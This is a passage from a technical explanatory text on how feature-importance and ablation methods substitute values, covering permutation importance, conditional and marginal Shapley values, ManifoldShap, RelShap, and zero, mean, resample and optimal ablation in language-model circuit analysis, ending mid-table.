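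Redundancy between features can lower their scores, and extrapolation can raise them. If one feature has a coefficient of 2, the linear theorem gives it a score of 8 times its variance. If the model instead splits that coefficient equally between two identical copies of the feature, each copy scores only 2 times the variance. This drop involves no extrapolation error. In a more flexible model, extrapolation can raise the scores again, and the analyst sees only the net result.

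Shuffling the two features together, so that each substitute pair comes from one real case, avoids new combinations of the two. In the payslip example, this gives an error rate of 0.5 for all four models, because it uses only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1). The joint shuffle measures how much the models depend on employment and payslips together, which separate scores cannot do, as Hooker and colleagues note. But the analyst learns nothing about either feature alone, and if the pair is correlated with a third feature, the shuffle again creates new combinations.

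### TRIP, a test for forests

Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, offer a way to check whether shuffling has made a forest extrapolate. For any input, the training cases in the leaf that it reaches are the only ones that determine a tree's prediction. They call these cases the input's leaf community and measure how far away they are:

leaf-community distance = sum of the distances from the input to the members of its leaf in every tree ÷ total number of members

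A large distance means that the forest is predicting from cases unlike the one it was given. Even a real case has some distance, so before training, Foote and Krizanc add a comparison feature of random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This feature is independent of all the others, so shuffling it cannot create an unusual combination. The distance measured after shuffling it shows how much to expect without extrapolation.

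For each case, the test takes the distance after shuffling the feature under examination and subtracts the distance after shuffling the comparison feature. It then averages these differences across cases. If neither shuffle caused more extrapolation, the two distances in each case would be interchangeable, so the test randomly swaps them within each case and recomputes the average, many times over. The p-value is the share of recomputed averages that are more extreme than the original, and a low p-value is a reason for caution about the feature's importance score.

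In simulations with eight features and 500 cases, two features with a correlation of 0.75 had p-values of 0.0001 to 0.0002, while the independent features had median p-values well above 0.5. The test also detected the dependence between two features that placed the cases around a circle. These features depend on each other completely but have a correlation of zero, so a table of correlations would have missed them. In another simulation, six features formed two correlated groups and the other two were independent. Permutation importance ranked the independent pair last, whereas conditional permutation, which shuffles a feature only among similar cases, ranked it first.

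Features with a correlation of only 0.25 were harder to judge. Their importance was slightly inflated, and half of their p-values lay between roughly 0.3 and 0.7. Foote and Krizanc advise against a fixed cut-off of 0.05 because even a little extrapolation can reorder features that are closely ranked.

They judged the test by whether low p-values coincided with large gaps between ordinary and conditional scores, but extrapolation is only one cause of such gaps. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated both scores for the exact formula behind the ten-feature simulation, which makes no extrapolation errors. At a correlation of 0.9, the score of x₁ is 0.167 under free shuffling but 0.033 with conditional substitutes, because x₂ already carries most of the same information. The test measures only distance, so a low p-value shows that the forest extrapolated but not how much this changed the score.

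With many features, all distances become similar and the test loses power. Foote and Krizanc saw this in simulations with 50 to 150 cases and up to 250 features, whichever distance formula they used. Before applying the test to a prostate cancer dataset, they kept the 630 most variable of 12,600 genes and combined them into seven summary features. Three of the seven had lower p-values and larger gaps between the two kinds of score, but the evidence was weak because there were only 34 test cases.

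The test does not apply to neural networks, because they have no leaf communities and every training case can influence every weight. An analyst could measure the distance to the nearest training cases instead, but this would be a poor guide to the network's output, because a network may behave well far from its data in one direction and badly a short distance away in another.

### Random draws compared with fixed values

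Merrick argues for random substitutes on the grounds that a value drawn from a feature's overall distribution is statistically independent of the outcome of the case that receives it, so it can't help predict that outcome. A random blood sugar reading will sometimes be dangerously low, but healthy and sick patients receive such readings equally often. Random draws also reduce the blind spot of fixed baselines, since an applicant with exactly the average income will usually receive a different income.

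Averaging over many draws can hide differences in their results. *The Explanation Game* (2019) proves that Shapley values computed against a distribution of reference cases are the average of those computed against each case separately. If a feature contributes +0.4 compared with half the reference cases and −0.4 compared with the other half, its average contribution is zero.

A random draw removes the real value and also adds misleading information. In a linear model, setting a feature to its mean raises the average squared error by β̂² times the feature's variance. Shuffling raises it by twice as much, even if all the features are independent, because the drawn values vary too. This doubling does not change how the features rank in a linear model, but the shuffled score overstates the accuracy lost by removing the feature's information by a factor of two.

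More draws make the score more precise but don't change the kind of inputs used to compute it. For model E in the payslip example, 10,000 draws give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.49 to 0.51 for the importance of employment. A million draws would narrow it to about 0.499 to 0.501. Half of the draws would still produce a customer with a job but no payslip, or the reverse.

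## Substitutes that depend on the other features

Conditional sampling avoids the impossible combinations that shuffling creates by drawing each substitute from the values the feature takes when the other features are held fixed. A substitute income for a 35-year-old nurse would come from the incomes of other 35-year-old nurses, not from the whole column. If the analyst can draw exactly from this narrower distribution, the altered cases have the same distribution as the real ones, and the score contains no off-distribution error. But the score measures something different, and the narrower distribution is hard to estimate.

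### How far a score falls

The change in meaning is easiest to see in a linear model. Suppose two features are jointly Gaussian, with the same variance s² and a correlation of r, and a model fitted by least squares gives the first feature the coefficient b. As with shuffling, the score under squared-error loss is 2b² times the variance of the distribution from which the substitute is drawn.

Marginal sampling draws from the whole column, which has variance s². Conditional sampling draws from the distribution of the first feature for the given value of the second. Knowing the second feature removes a share r² of the variance and leaves s²(1 − r²). The scores are therefore

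marginal importance = 2b²s²

conditional importance = 2b²s²(1 − r²)

The score falls from 2b²s² to 0.38b²s² at r = 0.9, and to 0.04b²s² at r = 0.99. The model and its coefficient stay the same, and a linear model has no extrapolation error to remove, so the whole fall occurs because the two scores measure different things. The marginal score measures how strongly the model responds to the feature, while the conditional score measures how strongly it responds to the part of the feature that the other feature doesn't predict.

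Borgonovo and colleagues prove a more general version for squared-error loss and a model that predicts perfectly. In that case, a feature's conditional importance is twice the average variance left in the output once all the other features are known. In the payslip example no variance is left, so both columns get a conditional score of zero in every model, even the one that uses only employment. An analyst who discarded every feature with a score of zero would discard both columns and could no longer predict anything.

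### Shuffling within groups

Exact conditional sampling would need many cases that agree on every other feature, and most datasets have none. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, approximated conditional sampling by using boundaries from the fitted forest to sort the cases into groups, then shuffling a feature only within each group.

Hospital data illustrate the purpose of substitutes that depend on the other features. Hospitals with more complications after surgery also have more deaths, but the association disappears among equally ill patients. The complication rate therefore helps predict deaths only when the severity of illness is unknown. An ordinary shuffle of the complication rate breaks its links to both severity and deaths, so the resulting score mixes the two effects.

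Part of the problem arises while the forest is growing, before any shuffling. Strobl and colleagues simulated twelve features, the first four of which had pairwise correlations of 0.9. The fourth had no effect on the outcome, but trees that could choose between several features picked it for the first split more often than independent features with a coefficient of −5. This happened because the first three features had coefficients of 5, 5 and 2, which gave the fourth a covariance with the outcome of 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, about twice the size of the independent features' covariance. Shuffling within groups changes the score but does not change these trees.

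The score depends heavily on the width of the groups. In the Gaussian example with r = 0.9, shuffling the first feature separately among cases with low and high values of the second gives a score of about 0.97, and using four equal groups gives about 0.61, while the exact value is 0.38. Narrower groups bring the score closer to the exact value but hold fewer cases to exchange, until each case is alone in its group and the shuffle does nothing. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, made part of this choice adjustable through a threshold that determines which other features the procedure takes into account. Moving the threshold makes the score more conditional or more marginal.

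Perhaps not every analyst should move it towards the conditional end. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, a letter on the vocabulary of random forests, discusses features that have no effect of their own but are correlated with one that does. Ordinary permutation can rank these features highly, which the letter calls "not outright wrong", because importance can reasonably be defined in several ways.

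### Shuffling what the other features cannot predict

Another approach is to predict the feature from the others, shuffle the prediction errors among the cases, and add each shuffled error to a prediction. The substitutes stay near the data but can still leave its range. Borgonovo and colleagues show this for two features that lie between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.95. Their remedy is to do the shuffling on a different scale:

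1. Rank the values in each column and replace each rank with the matching point on a standard bell curve.
2. On this scale, predict the tested feature from the others and compute the errors.
3. Shuffle the errors among the cases and add them to the predictions.
4. Use the ranks to convert the results back to the column's original scale.

The last step returns only values within the column's range. If the features have a joint Gaussian distribution after the first step (a Gaussian copula), the altered cases provably follow the same distribution as the real ones.

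In the ten-feature simulation, which meets this condition, the linear model's and neural network's scores were very close to the true conditional scores, while the forest's scores varied more. In the regression on the Boston data, this procedure caused the sharp fall in the zoning feature's score and lowered the crime score from about 95 to 0.65. Access to main roads and the tax rate became the top-ranked features, as they were for the neural network.

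Borgonovo and colleagues compared this procedure with knockoffs. A knockoff is a copy of a feature, made without looking at the outcome, such that swapping it with the original leaves the joint distribution of the features unchanged. *Panning for Gold* (2016) developed knockoffs as a way to select features while limiting the share of false discoveries. The analyst keeps a feature only if it does clearly better than its copy. Making the copies requires the distribution of the features, and the paper includes preliminary simulations of what happens when the analyst has the wrong distribution. Knockoffs can also serve as substitutes. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* describes a test by the statisticians Watson and Wright that uses knockoffs to see whether a feature reduces a model's loss once other features are known. The test works with any type of model.

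An exact duplicate of a feature meets the definition of a knockoff, but replacing the feature with its duplicate changes nothing. Useful knockoffs therefore have to differ from the originals as much as the other features allow.

In the Boston data, the zoning feature scored 54 with knockoffs made on the Gaussian scale and 0.72 with shuffled errors. Both procedures should produce realistic cases if the Gaussian assumption holds, so a gap this large suggests that the assumption failed here. An analyst would have had to run both procedures to see the gap.

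### Two ways to fill in absent features

Removing one feature at a time misses any information that two features share, as the zeros in the payslip example show. Shapley values deal with this by removing features in groups as well. For a model with n features,

Shapley value of feature i = sum over all sets S of other features of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of features in S and v(S) is the model's average output when it has the real values of the features in S and substitutes for the rest. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The two kinds of sampling give two versions of v:

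v(S), marginal = average of f(real values of S, remaining values from a randomly chosen case)

v(S), conditional = average of f over cases that have the same values of S

In the marginal version, the values of all features outside S come from one reference case. This keeps the links among those features but breaks their links with the features in S. Many papers call this version "interventional" and the conditional one "observational".

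The 2017 paper that introduced the common software, SHAP, defined the values conditionally, but SHAP computed marginal values as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal values are correct and that the conditional definition was wrong. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve the software by estimating the conditional values more accurately.

A small example contains most of the dispute. Let a model return b × x₁ and ignore x₂, and let both features have a joint Gaussian distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. Marginal sampling gives x₁ a Shapley value of b × x₁ and x₂ a value of zero. Under conditional sampling, learning x₂ first changes the expected output from 0 to b × r × x₂, while learning it second changes nothing. The average over the two orders gives

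conditional value of x₂ = ½ × b × r × x₂

and x₁ gets the rest. If r = 0.9 and both features equal 1, the feature that the model reads receives 0.55b and the feature that it ignores receives 0.45b.

### The case against marginal sampling

Some tables contain columns computed from other columns. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) consider a model with two independent features and a third that is their product. For a case with the values 2, 3 and 6, one step of the Shapley calculation keeps the 2 and the 3 but takes the third value from another case. The resulting row is almost always impossible, because its third value is not the product of the first two.

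Frye and colleagues make a broader argument from rules of this kind. Suppose the other columns determine a person's sex. One can then replace any model's sex input with the value worked out from those columns. The new model gives every real person the same output as the original, but because it never reads the sex column, its marginal Shapley value for sex is zero, as in their census experiment. Conditional Shapley values are identical for both models, because they are calculated only from inputs on which the models agree.

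Frye and colleagues also tested conditional Shapley values on a random forest trained to predict whether people had used LSD from ten yes/no features, such as whether they had used ecstasy. Ten features have only 1,024 possible subsets, so they could train a separate forest on each subset and calculate how much accuracy each feature added on average. These gains agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original forest. For a model that predicts as well as the data allow, the agreement follows from the definition, since v(S) becomes the true probability of the outcome given S. The result supports using conditional values to find which features are predictive, but it is less helpful for finding which features this particular forest uses.

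Marginal sampling also allows deliberate deception. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used data on criminal defendants, crime in American communities and German loan applicants. Their models based their predictions on race or sex alone for real inputs but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create, so the resulting explanations made the models look harmless. This works because artificial inputs are often easy to tell apart from real ones. A reassuring marginal explanation is therefore weak evidence when the model's owner has a reason to hide something.

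### The case against conditional sampling

Janzing and colleagues base their case for setting inputs by hand on the difference between learning a fact and entering a number. Learning that a person is tall changes how much one expects them to weigh, but entering a larger number in the height field does not change the weight field.

Their experiments give less support than the argument does. They fitted linear models to readings from smartphone sensors and took each feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean as the correct contribution. Marginal Shapley values came much closer to this than conditional ones. But Chen and colleagues give this product as the formula for the marginal Shapley value in a linear model, so the choice of correct answer guaranteed that marginal values would do better.

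Unused features can also receive credit in larger examples. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on 25,535 participants in an American health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They then included body-mass index in the explanation, although the model had never received it. Conditional sampling gave it part of the credit, and the shares of the other features fell. They think this could be useful when a lender removes a sensitive feature from a model that still depends on it through correlated features. They add that an analyst could also find those correlated features by looking at the correlations directly.

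The choice of columns affects the result, so two auditors who list different columns can report different numbers for the same decisions. Kumar and colleagues prove that adding an exact copy of a column can change the Shapley values of all the features, including those unrelated to the copy. For instance, let A and B be independent coin flips, and let a model return 1 only if both are 1. When both are 1, A and B each receive 0.375. If the table also contains C, a copy of B, then A receives 0.417 while B and C receive 0.167 each. Adding C raises A's value and lowers the combined value of B and C to 0.333, from the 0.375 that B had alone, although the model's outputs don't change.

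Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, work out a simpler case with any number of columns. Detectors of malicious software use features such as byte counts, text strings and file headers, which all come from the same file and often reflect the same underlying fact, for example that someone has compressed the program to disguise it. Suppose that m features each reveal this fact completely and the model reads only one of them. Whichever feature comes first in an order supplies all the information, and the others then add nothing. Each comes first in 1/m of the orders, so

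conditional Shapley value of each feature = (output − average output) / m

With ten such columns, the one that the model uses gets a tenth of the credit. The shares still add up to the whole effect, so an analyst who knows which columns belong together can sum them, though credit is harder to recover this way when the columns overlap only partly.

The value of an unused feature can also change sign. In the Gaussian example, with the same model and input, x₂ = 1 receives +0.45b if the correlation is 0.9 and −0.45b if it is −0.9. Mohseni and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever two datasets differ in how the unused feature relates to the used one. For example, a feature could seem to make a file more suspicious in one year's data and less suspicious in the next year's, even if the detector hasn't changed.

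They also added copies of features to EMBER-2018, a public malware detection dataset. With LightGBM, a widely used tree-based model, they added one copy of each of 20 features. The total credit of the originals fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5%, close to the 50% the formula predicts. Accuracy did not change. With XGBoost, a similar model, credit changed erratically as they added more copies. Some groups of features lost over 80% of their credit, and others briefly gained credit.

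These experiments are less clear than the proofs. Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed, but they explain the results by which copies the trees split on, and a tree can split on a new column only after retraining. Some of the credit probably moved because the retrained trees used the copies. Mohseni and colleagues do not recommend marginal sampling instead, because it mixes parts of different files into combinations no real program would have. In EMBER-2024, a newer dataset, some groups of features predicted best in combination, and marginal sampling breaks up such combinations.

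### Discarding unrealistic inputs

One compromise is to draw substitutes marginally but throw away the results that look unlike the data. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, call their version ManifoldShap, after the mathematical name for the thin region that data often occupy. The analyst first marks out a region Z that contains most of the real cases, for example by estimating how densely the data fill each part of the space. Then

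v(S) = average of f over the marginal draws that fall inside Z

The model's behaviour outside the region Z cannot affect the result. A larger region brings the values closer to ordinary marginal ones but gives less protection against off-distribution behaviour.

Taufiq and colleagues tested this with two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that returned the first. They counted how often each method gave more credit to the second feature, which the model ignored. Marginal sampling never did so in 500 cases, conditional sampling did so in more than 30% of them, and ManifoldShap did so in 4%. They then changed the model only outside a region meant to hold 99.9% of the data, so the model stayed accurate on real cases. Marginal sampling now gave the second feature more credit in more than half of the cases, and ManifoldShap did so in about 10%. In theory ManifoldShap's results should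 not have changed, so the increase probably reflects errors in estimating the region.

They repeated the exercise with rigged models like those Slack and colleagues had built. The models used only race on real inputs. On other inputs, they used columns that were correlated with race but irrelevant to the decisions on real inputs. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most cases and never ranked the irrelevant columns first. Marginal and conditional sampling both ranked the irrelevant columns first more often than race. However, the test was favourable to ManifoldShap because its region was the same one that determined when the rigged models changed their behaviour, whereas a real auditor would have to guess that region's boundary.

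ManifoldShap also stops being a compromise when few combinations of feature values are realistic. If two yes/no columns are always equal, the only realistic substitute for one of them is the value it already has. ManifoldShap then gives the same answer as conditional sampling and divides the credit equally between the columns, even if the model uses only one. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the inputs can distort a feature's contribution, especially when the data occupy a thin region of the input space.

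### Enforcing the rules of the database

Some impossible combinations break exact rules, and an analyst can exclude those without estimating any distribution. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) takes the rules from the database behind a table. The most common kind is a functional dependency, where the value of one column fixes the value of another. In the paper's example, a loan table lists each applicant's age and a life stage (young, middle or older) determined by that age. For a rejected applicant aged 35, Kernel SHAP, the usual marginal method, combines this age with the life stage "older" from another applicant. It ranks life stage as the main influence on the prediction, with a value of 0.23. RelShap sets the life stage to "middle" whenever the calculation includes the age of 35. Life stage then gets a value of zero, and age becomes the main influence.

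To test the method, Lee and colleagues built a model that returned 1 for applicants over 50 and 0 for everyone else, plus an extra amount that depended on life stage but appeared only when age and life stage contradicted each other. No real applicant could trigger the extra amount. They then checked how often each method tested a combination that broke the rule:

| Method | Share of tested combinations that broke the rule |
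|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP (marginal) | 31.8% |
| Conditional sampling, estimated from data | 4.8% |
| ManifoldShap | 5.1% |
| RelShap | 0% |

As the extra amount increased, Kernel SHAP more often gave life stage the larger share of credit. The two middle methods changed less but still ranked life stage first for many applicants. RelShap always ranked age first. The 4.8% figure shows why estimated conditional sampling doesn't fully protect against off-distribution error. A slightly wrong estimate still produces some impossible inputs, and the model's output on them can be arbitrarily large.

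Real tables contain many such rules. Across nine datasets, an average of between 64% and 74% of the combinations that ordinary methods tested broke at least one rule, and stricter sets of rules raised the figure further. Enforcing the rules usually changed the ranking of features by more than random variation would. It could also save time, because sets of features that the rules make equivalent need only one evaluation.

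RelShap excludes impossible inputs but still allows improbable ones. Shuffling one of two features with a correlation of 0.9 breaks no rule, so the inflated scores in the ten-feature simulation would remain. A model rigged to misbehave on rare but possible combinations could also escape detection. An automatic search for rules can also produce false ones. If no two applicants in a small table have the same income, income appears to determine every other column, including age. Lee and colleagues expect users to check the rules and warn that false ones would carry over into the explanations.

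### Asking about the model or the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose, with marginal sampling for questions about a particular model and conditional sampling for questions about the data. Their loan experiment supports the use of marginal sampling less than it seems to, because resetting a feature to its average in a linear model changes the output by exactly its marginal Shapley value, so the marginal ranking was bound to do well. The result still matters to an applicant who can change one feature and leave the others alone. Lenders who derive refusal reasons from Shapley values must also choose between marginal and conditional sampling.

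The model in the gene experiment was a lasso, a type of linear regression that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Chen and colleagues then tried an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over the group. Using marginal values for the elastic net, they found about as many relevant genes as they had using conditional values for the lasso. The conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, even though they simplified it by assuming Gaussian features, whereas fitting the elastic net took seconds. A scientist who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better by changing the model than by changing the sampling.

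An audit for discrimination doesn't fit neatly into either half of the division, because the auditor asks about a particular model but cares only about how it treats real people. If sex has a marginal value of zero and a large conditional value, the model may be using other columns that are correlated with sex, or it may behave differently on artificial inputs. Comparing real applicants who differ in sex but match on every other column would distinguish these explanations, because a model that never reads the sex column must give both applicants in a pair the same output. The comparison is impossible if the other columns determine sex, because no such pairs exist.

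## Ablating components inside a network

Conditional sampling is of little use inside a network. The same input determines the value of every component, so once an analyst holds the others fixed, the tested component can usually take only the value it already has. Researchers who study the internals of language models therefore use simpler substitutes, and they disagree about which distorts the results least.

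### Heads, neurons and circuits

Most of this research concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Attention heads carry information between tokens, and blocks of neurons, known as MLP blocks, process each token separately. Every head and block adds its output to the list:

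numbers after a layer = numbers before it + outputs of the heads + output of the MLP block

An analyst can replace one of these outputs and let the later layers compute as usual from the altered sum. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of these experiments, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. Analysts can also replace smaller units, such as single neurons or directions (weighted combinations of the numbers in a list).

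A circuit is a small set of components, or connections between them, that is supposed to explain how the network performs a task. The best-known circuit, in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Anna handed the keys to", where the right answer is "Tom".

### Four substitutes and a score

Let A(x) be the value of component A when the network runs on input x, and let f(x, a) be the network's output on x when A has the value a instead. The normal output is then f(x, A(x)). The common substitutes are:

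- Zero ablation: f(x, 0)
- Mean ablation: f(x, average of A over a dataset)
- Resample ablation: f(x, A(x′)), where x′ is another, randomly chosen input
- Counterfactual ablation: f(x, A(x*)), where x* is a copy of x without the information that the task needs, such as the same sentence with different names

Counterfactual ablation, a form of activation patching, requires researchers to design a suitable x* for each task, which is often difficult.

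*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's value into its average and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If a head outputs 5 on every input, it carries no information about the input, and mean ablation changes nothing. Zero ablation removes a constant that later layers may depend on, so it could change the network's output a great deal.

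To score a component, Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the network's output after ablation with its own original output, not with the right answer:

loss gap = average over inputs of L(f(x, a), f(x, A(x)))

For language models, L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the original and ablated networks give every next word the same probability, and it grows as the ablated network gives less probability to words that were likely under the original network.

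### Three objections to zero and the mean

In an appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) object to both fixed values. Their method tests an explanation of a network by swapping in values from other inputs wherever the explanation implies the swap should make no difference.

One objection to replacing a component's output with zero or its mean is that either value can be far from anything the component produces. For example, if the outputs are spread evenly around a circle, their mean is at the centre, where there are no outputs.

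Second, the effect on measured performance can go in either direction. Suppose a network predicts a number, and setting a certain module to its mean, a value it never takes in normal use, raises the prediction by 1. Mean ablation then raises the squared error from 4 to 9 on cases where the prediction was 2 too high, and lowers it from 4 to 1 where the prediction was 2 too low. The error changes in both sets of cases even though the module may normally play no part in either.

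Their third objection is that a fixed value removes variation the network may depend on. They imagine a network with three modules, trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The network normally uses the first two modules, but if the second is switched off, the third takes over and does almost as well. Zero ablation of the second module therefore barely changes the output, and mean ablation has the same effect if the module's mean is zero. Resampling does a lot of damage because the second module still sends a signal, but the wrong one.

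Chan and colleagues therefore prefer resampling. A resampled value is always one the component has produced on a real input, but its combination with the other components' values is usually new, just as shuffling a column creates new rows. They acknowledge this problem for cases where several components are irrelevant at once. Substitutes for four such components could come from one other input, from two or from four, and each choice tests a slightly different claim. By default, they take the irrelevant values that feed into the same later component from a single input, to keep some of the usual correlations.

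### Deletion and spoofing

Resampling has a different disadvantage, because it inserts information about another input. Li and Janson divide the damage from any ablation into two parts, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the actual input. Spoofing is the effect of false information in the substitute. This false information can make the network treat the actual input as a different one, or it can contradict information from the remaining components and produce a state that the later layers were never trained to handle.

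The two parts can differ greatly in size. Suppose that only one component distinguishes two equally common inputs, and that the network assigns 99% probability to the right answer on each. If the component's information disappeared, a sensible output would be 50% for each answer, which has a divergence of 0.64 from the original output. If the component instead took its value from the other input, the network would assign 99% to the wrong answer, and the divergence would be 4.5. Resampling picks the other input half the time, so its average divergence is 2.25, about three and a half times the divergence from losing the information alone. In Li and Janson's version of the example, the network assigns 100% to the right answer, and the average divergence under resampling is infinite.

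Nothing in this example has to be off-distribution, since the altered network may behave exactly as it does on the other input. Only the contradictory kind of spoofing corresponds to off-distribution error, so an analyst who made every internal state realistic would still have to deal with the kind in this example.

### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson's remedy, optimal ablation, is to search for the constant that does the least damage:

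a* = the value of a that minimises the average over inputs of L(f(x, a), f(x, A(x)))

By definition, no other constant has a smaller loss gap than a*. Neither does a random substitute, as long as the draw does not depend on the input. Its loss is the average, over the values that could be drawn, of the average loss from inserting each value on all inputs. None of these losses is below the loss for a*, so their average cannot be either. Zero, mean and resample ablation therefore all do at least as much damage as inserting a*. The argument fails for counterfactual ablation, because A(x*) depends on x and may still contain useful information about it.

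These substitutes are all independent of the actual input, so they all remove the same information. Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond what the optimal constant causes is spoofing.

In the payslip example, the models "E or P" and "E and P" each make no errors when employment is fixed at a suitable value, so their scores fall from 0.25 under resampling to 0. Model E still has an error rate of 0.5 whichever constant the analyst picks, because the payslip carries the same information but isn't an input to that model. Li and Janson would count model E's errors as deletion, because they ask what this particular function can do with the rest of it left unchanged.

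They computed the loss gap for all 156 components of GPT-2 small on the name task. They found the constants by gradient descent, starting from each component's mean and using separate constants for different positions in the sentence.

| Substitute | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
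| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation is unrelated to lost information, as is almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation. The gap in the counterfactual row is close to the optimal one for the median component but more than eight times as large on average, so a minority of components must have very large counterfactual gaps.

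Li and Janson count the close agreement with the counterfactual ranking in favour of their method, since counterfactual inputs share most of their words with the original and so cause few contradictions. The agreement is moderate support at best, because counterfactual ablation leaves much of the input's information in place and its ranking is no more certain to be correct than the others.

They also used optimal constants to look for where GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, recalls facts such as the city of the Eiffel Tower. An earlier method adds random noise to the words that name the subject, then restores the original values of a few layers at a time and measures how much of the right answer's lost probability returns. With noise, the best group of five attention layers restored 20.2% of the lost probability. With an optimal constant in place of the subject, the best group restored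 42.6%, while the average for groups centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. The optimal constant therefore concentrates the effect in fewer layers, which makes it easier to follow up. Neither method's results can be checked directly, however, because nobody knows where the model stores these facts.

### How the best constant can mislead

The optimal constant may be a value that the component never takes. Suppose a head outputs +1 when the answer is the first name and −1 when it is the second. The best constant might be 0, if later layers treat 0 as a tie, or 7, if they happen to respond to 7 with a good guess. The head outputs neither value in normal use, so the network was not trained to respond to either. Li and Janson restrict each head's constant to the space the head can write to, but that space includes values the head never outputs. Their procedure therefore searches a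 large off-distribution region for the constant that harms the network's performance least.

This can make a component seem less important than it is. Li and Janson acknowledge that their constants may activate mechanisms that the network did not previously use for the task. They think this unlikely for complex tasks, since spare mechanisms would waste capacity. But networks do contain backup mechanisms, and an intervention can activate a hidden pathway, as the next section discusses. A component can also seem more important than it is. If it always conveys exact information, perhaps no value of it is neutral, and even the best constant will include some spoofing.

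The constants are more likely to help the network perform the task when an analyst ablates most of it. Li and Janson searched for circuits of 1,000 connections for the name task and ablated everything else. With optimal constants, the loss was 32% lower than with counterfactual substitutes, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled values. They also compared the circuits their search found with one that researchers had worked out by hand. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 29% lower than the handmade one. With the other substitutes, even circuits smaller than the handmade one had losses 84% to 85% lower.

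They infer that optimal ablation is the fairer test because the handmade circuit, which is based on a detailed understanding of the network, should score well. But the constants are fitted, and fitting many of them at once could also improve a mediocre circuit's score. It would help to know how well random circuits of the same size score with their own optimal constants.

### Off-distribution states inside a network

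Li and Janson doubt that "off-distribution" is a useful term for internal components. One can often predict a neuron's value almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so replacing it with almost any other value creates a combination the network would practically never produce, even if the change is tiny and doesn't affect the output. By that standard, almost every ablation is off-distribution, including optimal ablation, so the label doesn't distinguish good substitutes from bad ones.

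They are right about a strict yes-or-no test. But features that determine one another also caused the problem in the payslip example, so if a network's components nearly determine one another, the problem affects most ablations rather than none. Deletion and spoofing describe the harm more precisely, but the optimal constant distinguishes the two only if it is itself harmless. An analyst needs some idea of how far an altered state lies from ordinary ones and whether later layers respond to the difference. The next section covers attempts to measure this.

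### Scores for whole circuits

To find out whether a circuit is sufficient for a task, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the network's performance remains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, define the result as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole network) − m(nothing))

where m is usually the network's score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one, and "nothing" means that every component has been replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole network.

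The choice of substitute affects both m(circuit) and m(nothing). Suppose the whole network has a lead of 4 for the right answer and the circuit alone has a lead of 3. If the substitutes give neither answer a lead in the empty network, m(nothing) is 0 and the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75. If they come from inputs with the opposite answer, m(nothing) is −4, and the same lead of 3 gives a faithfulness of 7/8, or 0.875.

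The substitute also partly determines the task. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the counterfactual sentence replaces one name with a random one, the circuit's task is to prefer the correct name to a random name. Zero ablation also destroys the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that supply it. Substituting averages taken over sentences with names preserves that information, so a smaller circuit is enough.

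The scores of published circuits depend heavily on what is replaced and what replaces it. The name circuit was reported to recover 87% of GPT-2 small's lead for the right name when whole heads outside it were replaced with averages. Replacing every connection outside the circuit instead raises the average recovery to nearly 150%, and results for individual sentences vary enormously. In Pythia 2.8B, another language model, a circuit for naming the sport that a famous athlete plays drops to zero accuracy when the components outside it are given resampled values instead of averages. A resampled value comes from a prompt about another athlete and pushes the network towards that athlete's sport.

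Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared keeping only a circuit's own connections with keeping every outgoing connection from its components. On a copying task in five Pythia models, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second, looser test.

A high faithfulness score can also come from removing components that interfere with the task. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) repeated its tests on two small Llama models with zero ablation. On the larger model, a comparison group of heads labelled "near-zero" had a keep-only faithfulness of 69.90, above the circuit's 63.95. Yet removing that group did much less damage than removing the circuit (5.59 against 16.04).

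Mueller and colleagues compared substitutes on several models. They used the same fast search method with mean, counterfactual and optimal ablation, then measured how far each circuit's faithfulness was from 1, averaged over many circuit sizes. Lower is better:

| Task and model | Found with mean ablation | Found with counterfactual ablation | Found with optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
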